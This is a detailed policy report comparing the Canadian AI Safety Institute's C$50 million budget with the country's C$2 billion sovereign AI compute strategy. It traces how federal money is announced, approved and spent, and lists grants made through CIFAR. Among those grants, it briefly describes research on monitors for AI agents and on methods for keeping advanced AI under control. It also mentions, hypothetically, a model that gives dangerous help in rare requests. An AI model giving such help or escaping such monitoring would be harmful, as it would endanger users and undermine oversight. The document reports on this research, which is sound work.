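# Canada's AI Safety Institute funding compared with its sovereign AI compute spending

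## What the safety institute and the compute strategy are, and how federal money is announced

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that researches the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (the Compute Strategy) is a federal programme that helps pay for the chips, servers and data centres that researchers and companies use to train and run AI systems. In its April 2024 budget, the government announced C$50 million over five years for the institute and C$2 billion over five years for computing, within a C$2.4 billion package of AI measures. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, houses CAISI and runs the Compute Strategy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a different body with the same initials.

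Canada announced C$40 for computing for every C$1 it announced for the institute. This ratio is hard to interpret because the two figures cover different kinds of spending, and the government may spend the money it announces in a budget late or only in part.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures, and carries out or funds research on the risks. Britain and the United States both announced plans for one in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where dozens of governments agreed to cooperate more closely on AI governance. *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that by April 2024 Britain had agreements with eight leading developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, for access to their models. The British and American institutes had also agreed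 to develop tests together, and a country without an institute had no obvious body to take part in that work.

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, told the news site The Logic at the summit that his office was exploring a Canadian institute. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped to found deep learning, quickly backed the idea and said it could help "keep Canada in the lead in AI". National standing was therefore part of the case from the start, alongside safety. The Government of Canada's news release for the launch, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), includes both motives. It lists disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as risks, and presents public trust as a way to secure the country's advantage in AI. CAISI joined the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first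 met in San Francisco the same month as the launch.

The institute's job is to assess risks, test systems and write guidance. It works through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that gives out grants, and the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal laboratory organisation. A commissioner's office was to enforce a proposed AI law, and Budget 2024 set aside a separate C$5.1 million for that office, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*.

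### Compute, and the comparison with the G7

Compute means computing power and the equipment that supplies it. A model needs compute during training, when it learns from data, and during inference, when it works on new data. Few firms own enough of the specialised chips, so most rent time on them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Before the 2024 budget, Canadian researchers and executives complained that the country had too little compute. The usual evidence was a ranking from *Can Canada Compute?* (Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, 2024), a March 2024 study for the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. It found that Canada had the least publicly available computing infrastructure in the G7, with half the performance of Britain's, the next lowest. Hemmadi gave the study's figures for November 2023, which count only machines under academic or public-sector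 control: 41 petaflops for Canada, 82 for Britain and almost 3,726 for the United States. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) McCarthy Tétrault's summary of the budget repeated the G7 claim but cited the same study, so it is not independent evidence.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because it compares totals, and Britain has about 68 million people to Canada's 40 million. Per million people, Canada had roughly 1.0 petaflops, slightly less than Britain's 1.2 but far less than the American figure of about 11. The count also leaves out commercial data centres, including the clusters that all three of the big American cloud companies already had in Canada.

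Applications for computing time are better evidence of a shortage. In 2022, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the non-profit that runs shared computers for researchers, received requests for almost five times as much time on its AI chips as it could provide. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen found no federal programme for private firms' computing needs, and reported that the price of cloud services limited how much firms used them.

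The study's options included a domestic supercomputer, subsidised cloud services and joint purchases with allies. It expressed doubt that full sovereignty over compute would be achievable or worth the cost. The government nevertheless put "sovereign" in the name of its programme.

### What "sovereign" means

Canada long avoided a single formal definition of sovereign AI, as a BetaKit commentary, *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty*, pointed out. In practice, "sovereign" can refer to where the machines and data are, who owns and controls them, or whose law governs them. Federal programmes have combined these meanings in different proportions.

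The AI Compute Access Fund is the part of the Compute Strategy that subsidises computing costs for small and medium-sized firms. In the phase that started in March 2025, according to McIntyre (2026) in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, a firm could claim 67 per cent of its costs from either a Canadian-owned provider or the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one, if the infrastructure and data stayed in Canada. Under new rules introduced in November 2026, the fund covers up to 80 per cent of eligible costs at a provider with Canadian owners and decision-makers, and up to 50 per cent at a foreign company's subsidiary. An ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that this definition of sovereign AI applies only to the fund.

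The AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) is to pay for a large public supercomputer. ISED's *Program guide* for applicants requires that the machine be in Canada and that Canadian institutions decide who uses it and for what. But Canadian entities may own the core equipment or control it by contract, and the parts may come from abroad. Only a Canadian non-profit or post-secondary institution can lead a bid.

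Governing law is the hardest part to secure. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, published in December 2026, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) pointed out that Canadian ownership does not keep data out of reach of the CLOUD Act, a US law under which American courts can order companies to hand over data stored abroad. The test is whether the company has sufficient links to the United States and controls the records. A Canadian firm with American operations can meet both conditions. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, had already conceded the general point in an October 2025 white paper. According to *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty* (Osman, 2025), the board considered total control possible only where the government runs a service itself or uses a provider that operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

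Under the 2025 rules, "sovereign" compute money could lawfully become revenue for the Canadian arm of an American cloud company, so the label is less useful for comparing budgets than it might seem.

### From April 2024 to November 2026

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the package in Montreal on 7 April 2024, nine days before the budget. Champagne launched CAISI on 12 November and the Compute Strategy on 5 December. The strategy divided the C$2 billion already announced in the budget among commercial data centres, public supercomputers and the Access Fund, and added no new money (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024).

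Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, and in May he made Evan Solomon the country's first minister of artificial intelligence. The new government put more weight on sovereignty. On 4 June 2026 Carney released AI for All, a national AI strategy. According to Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, the strategy seeks to reduce reliance on American technology companies. In the strategy, the government also promised more money for both CAISI and compute.

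Champagne, by then finance minister, tabled Budget 2026 on 5 November 2026. It proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, along with money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). (Megawatts measure the electricity that a data centre can draw, which is how the industry states its size.)

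### How a federal dollar moves

A Canadian budget is a financial plan and does not authorize spending, as the House of Commons' *Financial Procedures* explains. Two further steps come between the announcement and the payment, and each leaves a record in a different place.

| Stage | What has happened | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The government has promised a sum, often over several years | Budgets, strategies, news releases |
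| Approved | Parliament has authorised a department to spend up to a limit in one fiscal year | Main and Supplementary Estimates, and the appropriation acts that follow |
| Awarded | A department has committed money to a named recipient | News releases and the federal database of grants and contributions |
| Spent | The department has paid | Public Accounts of Canada |

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March. The government tables its Main Estimates, which set out each department's spending plans, by 1 March and requests any further money through Supplementary Estimates during the year. The House of Commons votes on these requests before its three supply periods end on 26 March, 23 June and 10 December (Library of Parliament, 2025). Some spending is authorized by other legislation and does not need an annual vote. Because most approvals cover a single year, the C$2 billion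 for compute, which runs from 2024–25 to 2028–29, does not appear as one line in the Estimates. Parliament approves it year by year within the totals of several departments.

SCIP shows how long a federal award can take. The money for it was part of the Budget 2024 announcement. ISED took statements of interest in 2025 and opened the call for full applications on 15 April 2026, almost two years after the budget. Even then, ISED warned applicants that the call created no obligation to pay anyone until Parliament had provided the money and both sides had signed a contribution agreement, the contract that sets the terms of a federal award. However, the announcement of the call, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), states that the Compute Strategy "has made targeted investments" in all three of its parts, including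 public supercomputing. Some money for existing public machines may well have gone out by that date, but none could yet have gone to a winning bid for the new supercomputer. In federal news releases, "invest" can refer to any stage in the table.

The Access Fund is further along. Applications opened in June 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), and on 12 May 2026 the government awarded the first C$66 million to 44 projects, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. Any of this money that ISED pays out by 31 March 2027 will count as spending for 2026–27. The Public Accounts for that year are due in autumn 2027.

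Such a lag is normal. *Executive Summary* (Pu, 2025), a Library of Parliament guide to the financial cycle, explains that the government usually presents the accounts in the October after the fiscal year ends, and that the Auditor General audits the consolidated statements. The accounts for April 2024 to March 2025, the first year of the compute funding, reached Parliament on 7 November 2025, according to *Minister Ali tables the 2025 Public Accounts* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). A payment made early in a fiscal year can take a year and a half to appear in the accounts.

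Another reason CAISI's costs are hard to trace is that the Public Accounts report spending by government organisation. The institute is an office inside ISED that pays for work at the NRC and through CIFAR, so its costs are spread across the accounts of larger bodies.

### Why the two figures do not match

Even if both sums had reached the same stage on the same day, they would pay for different things. CAISI's money pays for research, mostly scientists' time. Most of the compute money goes to equipment, buildings or other people's cloud bills, and the price of all these depends heavily on the world market for AI chips. ISED told SCIP applicants that the price of the most advanced chips had recently risen significantly. If chip prices doubled, the government would need twice the money for the same number of chips, and the ratio of compute to safety spending would grow even if ministers' views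 on safety had not changed.

Safety and compute spending also overlap, since safety researchers need computers. Britain promised £1.7 billion (C$2.92 billion) for new supercomputers, and Hemmadi noted that AI safety scientists were among the intended users. In Canada, SCIP can fund work on the safe and responsible use of AI, among other activities. Some of the C$2 billion could therefore support safety research, but no budget figure sets the amount, and a public supercomputer will also serve many researchers who don't work on safety.

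## How to read the C$2.4 billion package of 2024

In a news release of 7 April 2024, the Prime Minister of Canada listed six measures totalling C$2,405.1 million. Budget 2024, published on 16 April, gives the period for each measure (Department of Finance Canada, 2024). All sums in the table are announced amounts.

| Measure | C$ million | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Strategy and AI Compute Access Fund | 2,000 | Five years from 2024–25 | Give researchers and young firms access to computing power, and encourage Canadian-owned infrastructure |
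| Regional development agencies | 200 | Five years from 2024–25 | Help AI start-ups reach the market, and speed up the use of AI in sectors such as farming and health care |
| NRC AI Assist Program | 100 | Five years from 2024–25 | Help small and medium-sized firms build and deploy AI |
| Sectoral Workforce Solutions Program | 50 | Four years from 2025–26 | Retrain workers whose jobs AI may affect |
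| CAISI | 50 | Five years from 2024–25 | Study the risks of advanced AI and protect against them |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 | 2025–26 only | Begin enforcing a proposed AI law |
| **Total** | **2,405.1** | | |

Official documents differ on what the C$2.4 billion contains. In the budget, the finance department listed only four measures after the figure (compute, regional agencies, AI Assist and affected workers), which total C$2,350 million. CAISI and the commissioner appear on the next page, under the heading "Safe and Responsible Use of AI", so someone who reads only the budget could reasonably conclude that CAISI's money came on top of the C$2.4 billion. In a consultation paper that summer, ISED included CAISI as a fifth measure but left out the commissioner, for a total of exactly C$2,400 million. The Government of Canada's *Economic Growth and Productivity*, a background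 note from budget day, put the package at "over $2.4 billion", which is accurate only if the commissioner's money is included.

Two unrelated figures resemble those in the package. The government said that it had invested more than C$2 billion in AI since 2017, but that earlier spending is separate from the C$2 billion for compute. The background note also lists another C$2.4 billion, for research grants and scholarships in all fields.

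### The plan for each year

The budget's tables don't list CAISI or compute separately. The finance department grouped compute with the three other measures on its list, and CAISI with the commissioner and a C$3.5 million contribution to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that Canada and France founded. The first two rows below are the department's figures, and the others are estimates made by subtracting the smaller measures.

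| C$ million, announced | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening Canada's AI Advantage | 85 | 210 | 440 | 720 | 895 | 2,350 |
| Safe and Responsible Use of AI | 11 | 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 59 |
| Compute (estimate) | 25 | 138 | 368 | 648 | 823 | 2,000 |
| CAISI (estimate) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Compute to CAISI (estimate) | 3 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 37 to 1 | 65 to 1 | 82 to 1 | 40 to 1 |

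Because of rounding, some rows miss their totals by one or two million dollars.

The CAISI estimate is fairly secure. From 2026–27 onwards, nothing else is in its row, so the full C$10 million a year is for the institute. For the first two years, the estimate subtracts the commissioner's C$5.1 million and assumes an even split of the C$3.5 million for the Global Partnership.

The compute estimate depends on a bigger assumption, that the government planned to spread the other three measures evenly over their periods. They would then cost C$60 million in 2024–25 and C$72.5 million in each later year. The AI Assist request supports this assumption. According to ISED, the NRC requested C$19.7 million for 2024–25, and an even spread would give C$20 million. There is no such check for the regional agencies or the retraining programme. But even if all C$350 million for the other measures fell in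 the last two years, at least C$1,265 million of the compute money, or 63 per cent, would still fall in those years. With an even spread, the share would be nearly three-quarters. CAISI was due to receive 40 per cent of its money in the same two years.

The 40 to 1 ratio of compute to safety spending covers the full five years. Over the first two years, to 31 March 2026, the plan implies a ratio of only about 8 to 1, because the budget scheduled most of the compute money for later. A ratio well below 40 to 1 in payments to that date would not by itself show a shift towards safety.

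Actual payments can also differ from the plan. In its quarterly financial report to December 2025, ISED said that payments often begin years after negotiations start, and that it works with central agencies to move funding into later years where necessary. CAISI may also have started with slightly less money than planned. In November 2024, ISED asked Parliament for C$6.8 million to establish the institute, less than the estimated C$9 million or so, although it had one more chance to request money that fiscal year.

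### The arithmetic

The 40 to 1 ratio comes from dividing the C$2 billion announced for compute by the C$50 million announced for CAISI. Both sums cover five years from 2024–25, so their annual averages, C$400 million and C$10 million, have the same ratio. Averages are more useful when the periods differ, as with the retraining programme, which also has C$50 million but over four years, or C$12.5 million a year.

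CAISI accounts for C$50 million of the C$2,405.1 million package, or about 2.1 per cent. Rounding the total to C$2,400 million gives the same percentage. Compute accounts for C$2,000 million, or about 83 per cent, and the other four measures make up the remaining 15 per cent.

CAISI's funding equals 2.5 per cent of the compute funding (50 ÷ 2,000), or 2.4 per cent of the two combined (50 ÷ 2,050). These percentages could be mistaken for different roundings of one number, so a writer who gives either one needs to say what it is a percentage of.

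### Paying for machines and paying for people

Compute money goes mostly to machines and safety money mostly to researchers, so equal sums would not mean equal priority, and the ratio between the two does not measure how much the government cared about each goal.

If a safety researcher costs C$200,000 a year including overheads (a round figure for illustration), CAISI's average annual budget would support 50 researchers, and the compute budget would support 2,000. An institute can do useful work with 2,000 people, 50 or even ten, but a large supercomputer is much harder to scale down. In its consultation paper, ISED gave the example of France, which was putting US$283 million into a single machine, the Jules Verne. That is several times CAISI's five-year budget, and it covers only about half of the machine's cost.

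Federal documents support this description of the two programmes, with some complications. ISED awarded C$27 million, or 54 per cent of CAISI's announced funding, under a single research agreement that runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to a federal grants database. One of the agreement's stated aims is to train and keep highly qualified people.

Most of the compute money passes through ISED to other organisations. According to the department's quarterly report, its 2025–26 spending limit for grants and contributions under its compute programmes rose by C$139.4 million from the year before, while the limit for its own costs of running the Compute Strategy rose by C$4.8 million. These are increases, not full budgets, but they suggest that administration takes a small part of the money. Because most of the money goes to other organisations, "capital" describes what those recipients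 buy. The compute money is not in ISED's separate capital budget, which covers the department's own purchases.

Some compute money pays for people. Under SCIP, ISED will cover staff salaries for time spent on the project, as well as the cost of building, buying, leasing and running the supercomputer. It usually limits general operating costs, such as administrative salaries, rent and travel, to 15 per cent. The Logic reported that the government plans to spend most of SCIP's money on building the machine. The C$300 million Access Fund, by contrast, will not provide the government with a machine.

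The government announced the C$2 billion, and so set the 40 to 1 ratio, before deciding how much would go to construction and how much to subsidies. ISED consulted on this from June to September 2024. The options included building new infrastructure with private partners, subsidizing computing time for AI developers, and offering grants or tax and energy incentives to the companies that supply it.

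The difference between machines and salaries also affects what is left when the funding ends. Budget 2024 gave neither programme permanent money. The finance department lists an "ongoing" amount for measures the government intends to keep funding, such as C$199.8 million a year for graduate scholarships and fellowships. CAISI had none, so its funding under the 2024 plan stopped in March 2029. An institute that cannot pay its researchers soon loses them, while a supercomputer lasts for some years after its purchase if someone pays for power and upkeep. According to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*, bidders must show how they would keep the machine running after the initial funding period.

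### Comparing CAISI with similar programmes

High hardware prices help explain why the compute budget is large, but not why CAISI's budget is C$50 million rather than C$100 million or C$200 million. For that question, a more useful comparison is with the parts of the package that, like CAISI, pay mainly for people's work.

AI Assist is probably the closest match to CAISI. It supports firms' research, product development and testing, and it received C$100 million, twice as much as CAISI over the same five years. Including the C$200 million for the regional agencies, the government announced six times as much to help firms develop and adopt AI as for CAISI. The match is imperfect because some of that money may pay for equipment, but these ratios depend far less on the price of chips than a comparison with compute spending does. Commercial use of AI still received more than safety research.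 The retraining programme, which also depends on staff, received the same total as CAISI.

The time a new institute needs to hire cannot explain CAISI's low total, because its planned budget stayed at about C$10 million a year to the end instead of rising as the institute grew. AI Assist, by contrast, could use an existing channel. The NRC's industrial research programme, which runs AI Assist, had already given C$705.8 million to 1,111 AI-related firms since 2017, according to the Prime Minister's release. (This is a different sum from the C$705 million for SCIP.)

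### Which ratio answers which question

The ratio depends on which sums are compared. This table uses only the money announced in Budget 2024 and the amounts ISED later assigned within the C$2 billion.

| What is compared | Calculation | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assist and CAISI | 100 ÷ 50 | 2 to 1 | How does help for firms that build and deploy AI compare with the institute? |
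| AI Assist plus regional agencies, and CAISI | 300 ÷ 50 | 6 to 1 | How does all the package's support for commercial AI, apart from compute, compare with the institute? |
| SCIP and CAISI | 705 ÷ 50 | 14 to 1 | How does one new public supercomputer compare with the institute? |
| All public computing infrastructure and CAISI | 1,000 ÷ 50 | 20 to 1 | How do publicly funded machines compare with the institute, without the money for commercial data centres and firms' computing bills? |
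| All compute, and the budget's whole "safe and responsible" group | 2,000 ÷ 58.6 | 34 to 1 | How does compute compare with everything that the finance department itself classed as safe and responsible AI? |
| All compute and CAISI | 2,000 ÷ 50 | 40 to 1 | How much did the government announce for compute for each dollar for the institute? |
| Rest of the package and CAISI | 2,355.1 ÷ 50 | 47 to 1 | How much did the government announce for everything else for each dollar for the institute? |

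The 14 to 1 ratio leaves out C$1,295 million of compute money, so it doesn't represent the whole programme, though it has some appeal because it compares public research projects with each other. Its C$705 million figure for the supercomputer is also out of date. ISED now offers up to about C$890 million over seven years from 2026–27, according to its guide for applicants, and the FAQ attributes that sum to the 2024 and 2025 budgets combined. Dividing it by CAISI's C$50 million gives about 18 to 1, but this compares supercomputer money from two budgets with CAISI money from one, over different periods. A fair update would include later funding for both.

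At the other end, the ratio of 47 to 1 compares the institute with everything else in the package, including worker retraining and even the commissioner who was to enforce the AI law, which makes the split look wider. Counting the commissioner's C$5.1 million as safety spending lowers the ratio to 43 to 1 (2,350 ÷ 55.1). Both ratios measure how small a part of the package safety was, so presenting either as the ratio of compute to safety is a mistake.

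The right ratio of compute spending to institute funding is still 40 to 1, as long as the writer says that it refers to money announced over five years. It covers only direct programme spending. Budget 2024 also proposed to let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of computers, data-processing equipment, network equipment and patents if they put them to use before 2027. The finance department estimated that this would cost C$2.1 billion over the first three years, but only C$725 million over five, because the government recovers C$1.375 billion in the last two years, when firms have less left to deduct. Adding the C$725 million to compute would raise the ratio to 54.5 to 1, but the tax break applies to an accountant's office computers as well as to an AI firm's servers, and the department gave no separate figure for AI.

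## Where the institute's C$50 million goes

Three organisations share CAISI's C$50 million. CIFAR receives C$27 million for a research programme. The remaining C$23 million covers an office inside ISED and research at the NRC, and public records do not show how it is split between them. By 31 March 2026, after two of the five fiscal years of funding, CIFAR had awarded about C$4 million to research projects.

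These figures cover only the money from Budget 2024. In June 2026 the government promised CAISI another C$50 million, part of more than C$200 million for CAISI and Canada's three national AI institutes, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). Those institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, and their researchers do much of the work that CAISI pays for.

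### Who chooses the work

The ISED office coordinates policy and handles relations with other countries' institutes, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the minister. An outside panel, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, advises the government on what CAISI should study.

The government sets the agenda for the NRC's projects, which serve federal priorities under a memorandum of understanding with ISED. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples. By December 2025, CAISI had started 13 projects through the NRC, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, benchmarks for testing models, and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. ISED listed these subjects without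 giving the projects' costs.

CIFAR has more freedom and steers its own programme. Professors Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal are its co-directors. They sit on a research council with nine other people from the three national institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). For its first topics, the programme drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that Yoshua Bengio leads.

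The co-directors chose to start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, bias and loss of privacy, and to set aside for now the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also ruled out research on AI's energy use, to keep a small budget focused. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI research strategy at CIFAR, called bias and disinformation urgent but said CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. A month after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, still considered it unclear whether the institute would prioritize the most serious risks.

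### Estimating the other C$23 million

The payments to CIFAR give a rough idea of what is left for the ISED office and the NRC. ISED paid CIFAR C$2,999,545 for CAISI in 2024–25, C$455 below the limit, according to the Public Accounts of Canada, *Section 18* (2025). ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* schedules C$6 million for each of the next three years. Another C$6 million in 2028–29, when the agreement ends, would bring the total to C$27 million.

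| C$ million | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, announced (estimate from Budget 2024) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| CIFAR | 3 (spent) | 6 (planned) | 6 (planned) | 6 (planned) | 6 (inferred) | 27 |
| Left for the ISED office and the NRC | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 23 |

The yearly figures in the first and last rows fall C$1 million short of their totals because of rounding in the budget.

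From 2025–26 onwards, the office and the NRC's projects share about C$4 million a year. The C$6 million for the first year is probably too high. ISED requested C$6.8 million for CAISI that autumn, and C$3 million of it went to CIFAR, which leaves C$3.8 million. The difference of about C$2 million may have moved to later years.

It is unclear how much of this reaches the NRC. In the same round of requests, ISED listed no money for CAISI under the NRC. The NRC gained a net C$0.8 million from five transfers between departments, while ISED lost a net C$4.6 million through seven. Those transfers could include money for CAISI, but ISED did not itemise them.

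The Public Accounts of Canada don't settle it either. They list payments to outside organisations by programme, which is why CIFAR's C$3 million is visible. ISED's operating costs, which include salaries and in-house research, appear as a single total for the whole department, C$774.4 million in 2024–25. If the entire C$3.8 million had stayed at ISED, it would have been about 0.5 per cent of that total. The NRC has no CAISI line among its grants and contributions, as one would expect if its own scientists do the work.

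The Public Accounts show that CIFAR had received money by March 2025, although the departmental plan gives 2025–26 as the programme's first year and forecasts no spending for 2024–25. The Public Accounts are the better source because they record what the department paid. The ISED grant disclosure supports them, as it lists an agreement that began on 8 November 2024.

### What CIFAR has awarded

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 each, and two were longer projects called Solution Networks. CIFAR had offered up to C$700,000 per network over two or three years, so both must have received the maximum for the awards to total C$2.4 million.

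| Announced | Awards | C$ | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst Grants | 1,000,000 | Misinformation (two), trustworthy models (four), safety in real-world uses (four) |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks | 1,400,000 | AI-generated material in the justice system; bias against dialects in AI models |
| February 2026 | Four alignment grants | 660,000 | Methods for keeping advanced AI under control |
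| March 2026 | Further awards | Over 1,000,000 | Social and technical problems of AI safety |
| **Total** | | **About 4,100,000** | |

The last row of awards is based on a headline dated 28 March 2026, listed with Davidson's article. The total includes this money on the assumption that it came from CAISI's programme.

CIFAR's C$27 million also covers spending not shown in the table, including subsidies for the three national institutes to hire staff scientists to work on safety, Hemmadi reported. These subsidies may explain why CIFAR counts two projects among the programme's achievements for 2025 even though neither is a Catalyst Grant or a Solution Network. In one, the Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, and in the other, Mila set up a studio to study the risks of companion chatbots and build safeguards for vulnerable users.

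Every Catalyst Grant went to a team with at least one member from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, and these institutes also have people on the research council. That overlap is hard to avoid in a country with a small AI research community, but it means the programme has so far mostly added safety projects to established laboratories. Each of the ten teams includes a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom an older federal programme already supports.

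### What a grant buys

A Catalyst Grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). If two people split C$100,000, each gets C$50,000 and nothing is left for equipment. So the grant is cheap partly because other budgets pay for the professor, the building and usually the computers. Davidson counted more than 55 experts on the 12 projects of 2025, or at most about C$44,000 per expert, so most of them cannot be living on CAISI money alone.

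Bengio, who also founded the safety non-profit LawZero, received one of the ten grants. His project uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many different candidate answers, with better-scoring ones appearing more often. Here the candidates are hidden reasons that could lie behind something a person has said, and the system estimates how accurate each one is. Bengio wants to use the method in a monitor for AI agents, which would need to consider several explanations of an agent's behaviour because the most obvious one may be wrong.

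Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, is using a grant to design safety systems for laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments. The design borrows from aviation. A physical recorder, like an aircraft's black box, logs events. Several AI agents monitor the laboratory's operations, and a digital twin (a live computer model of the laboratory) tracks conditions in the room. Aspuru-Guzik hopes other laboratories will adopt the resulting benchmarks. The project addresses a narrow but physical danger, since a mistake in a chemistry laboratory can cause a fire or a toxic release.

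The February 2026 grants are larger, at C$165,000 for a year with a possible second year, and they come with computing time. One went to Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who is trying to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. After *n* tests without a failure, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 10,000 such tests rule out only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

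Statisticians who study rare events have methods for this problem. In importance sampling, for example, a tester samples risky requests more often, then gives those results less weight to recover the true rate. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that evaluators of language models make little use of such methods. If Jiang's project succeeds, testers could compare two models that both look perfect in an ordinary test. That would be a good return on a C$165,000 grant, though funded research often falls short of its proposal.

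### The C$1 million for the Alignment Project

Those four grants are Canada's part of the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). Alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR. The project had C$29 million from a coalition including Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, so Canada's contribution equalled about 3 per cent of that amount.

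The known awards from this contribution went to researchers at Canadian universities. Besides Jiang, they are:

- Zhijing Jin in Toronto, who is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together
- Linglong Kong in Alberta, who is studying whether corrective training can reliably remove bad behaviour from a model already in use
- Yonatan Kahn in Toronto, who is using simulated particle physics data, where the right answers are known, to test how AI models learn

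One year of all four projects costs C$660,000. The remaining C$340,000 of the C$1 million contribution could extend two projects for a second year, but not all four. CIFAR has counted the four among the projects of its CAISI programme, which suggests that the contribution comes out of its C$27 million. If so, adding the contribution to CAISI's budget would count the same money twice.

The computing time matters because Canadian academics have little of it. Papernot told a CIFAR webinar in February 2025 that the C$2 billion for compute was "really just keeping us afloat", Lowey reported.

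### Awards compared with an even pace

If the institute had spent a steady C$10 million a year, it would have spent C$20 million by 31 March 2026. CIFAR's C$4.1 million in project awards is about 20 per cent of that. This comparison is unfair to CIFAR, which was never going to receive the whole C$50 million. Two other comparisons are more reasonable.

| Yardstick, to 31 March 2026 | C$ million | CIFAR's awards as a share |
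|---|---|---|
| Two-fifths of CAISI's C$50 million | 20.0 | 20% |
| Two-fifths of CIFAR's C$27 million | 10.8 | 38% |
| ISED's actual and planned payments to CIFAR | 9.0 | 45% |

The 45 per cent figure is the fairest of the three, because ISED planned a smaller payment for the first year, when the institute existed for less than five months. More than half of the money due to CIFAR by that date had still not gone to a project in the table. Staff scientists at the national institutes and the cost of running the programme account for some of the gap, but there is no published figure for either. ISED may also have paid less than it planned in 2025–26, which the Public Accounts for that year should show.

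The share of CAISI's budget that has been "awarded" depends on which awards are counted. ISED's agreement with CIFAR covered more than half of the budget within a week of the institute's launch. Sixteen months later, CIFAR's own awards to researchers amounted to 8 per cent of it. A comparison with compute spending should count awards at the same level for both programmes.

ISED can also spend money before CIFAR awards grants. ISED paid out its C$3 million for 2024–25 by the end of the fiscal year, and CIFAR announced its first grants in June 2025. The fact that ISED spent nearly all of that year's limit is good evidence that it paid on time, but almost no evidence of how much safety research took place.

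Awards could have been slow in the early years because the programme was new. CIFAR had to appoint a research council, which it announced on 3 February 2025, then collect proposals by 27 February and judge them. The first grants came about seven months after the launch, which is not slow for a new research programme, and the winners then had to recruit postdocs. If start-up time explains the slow awards, the money will arrive late and awards will rise as new competitions open.

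But the same low figures could mean that the institute lacks the capacity to use its budget well. It may have too few staff to run competitions, or there may be too few qualified researchers to apply. Small grants add to the problem, because spending C$6 million a year in grants of C$100,000 would take 60 grants, six times as many as CIFAR made in 2025. If capacity is the limit, awards will stay flat after the start-up period, and extra money will make little difference.

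So far the pattern fits a late start somewhat better. CIFAR awarded about C$1.7 million in the first three months of 2026, compared with C$2.4 million in all of 2025. At that rate, it would award about C$6.6 million in a full year, slightly more than ISED planned to pay. But two announcements are weak evidence of a trend, and they contain no information about capacity at ISED or the NRC.

### Staff and model testing

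ISED's briefings describe what the CAISI office does but not how many people work there. At the illustrative cost of C$200,000 a person used earlier, C$4 million a year would pay for at most about 20 people at ISED and the NRC combined, with nothing left for equipment, travel or contractors.

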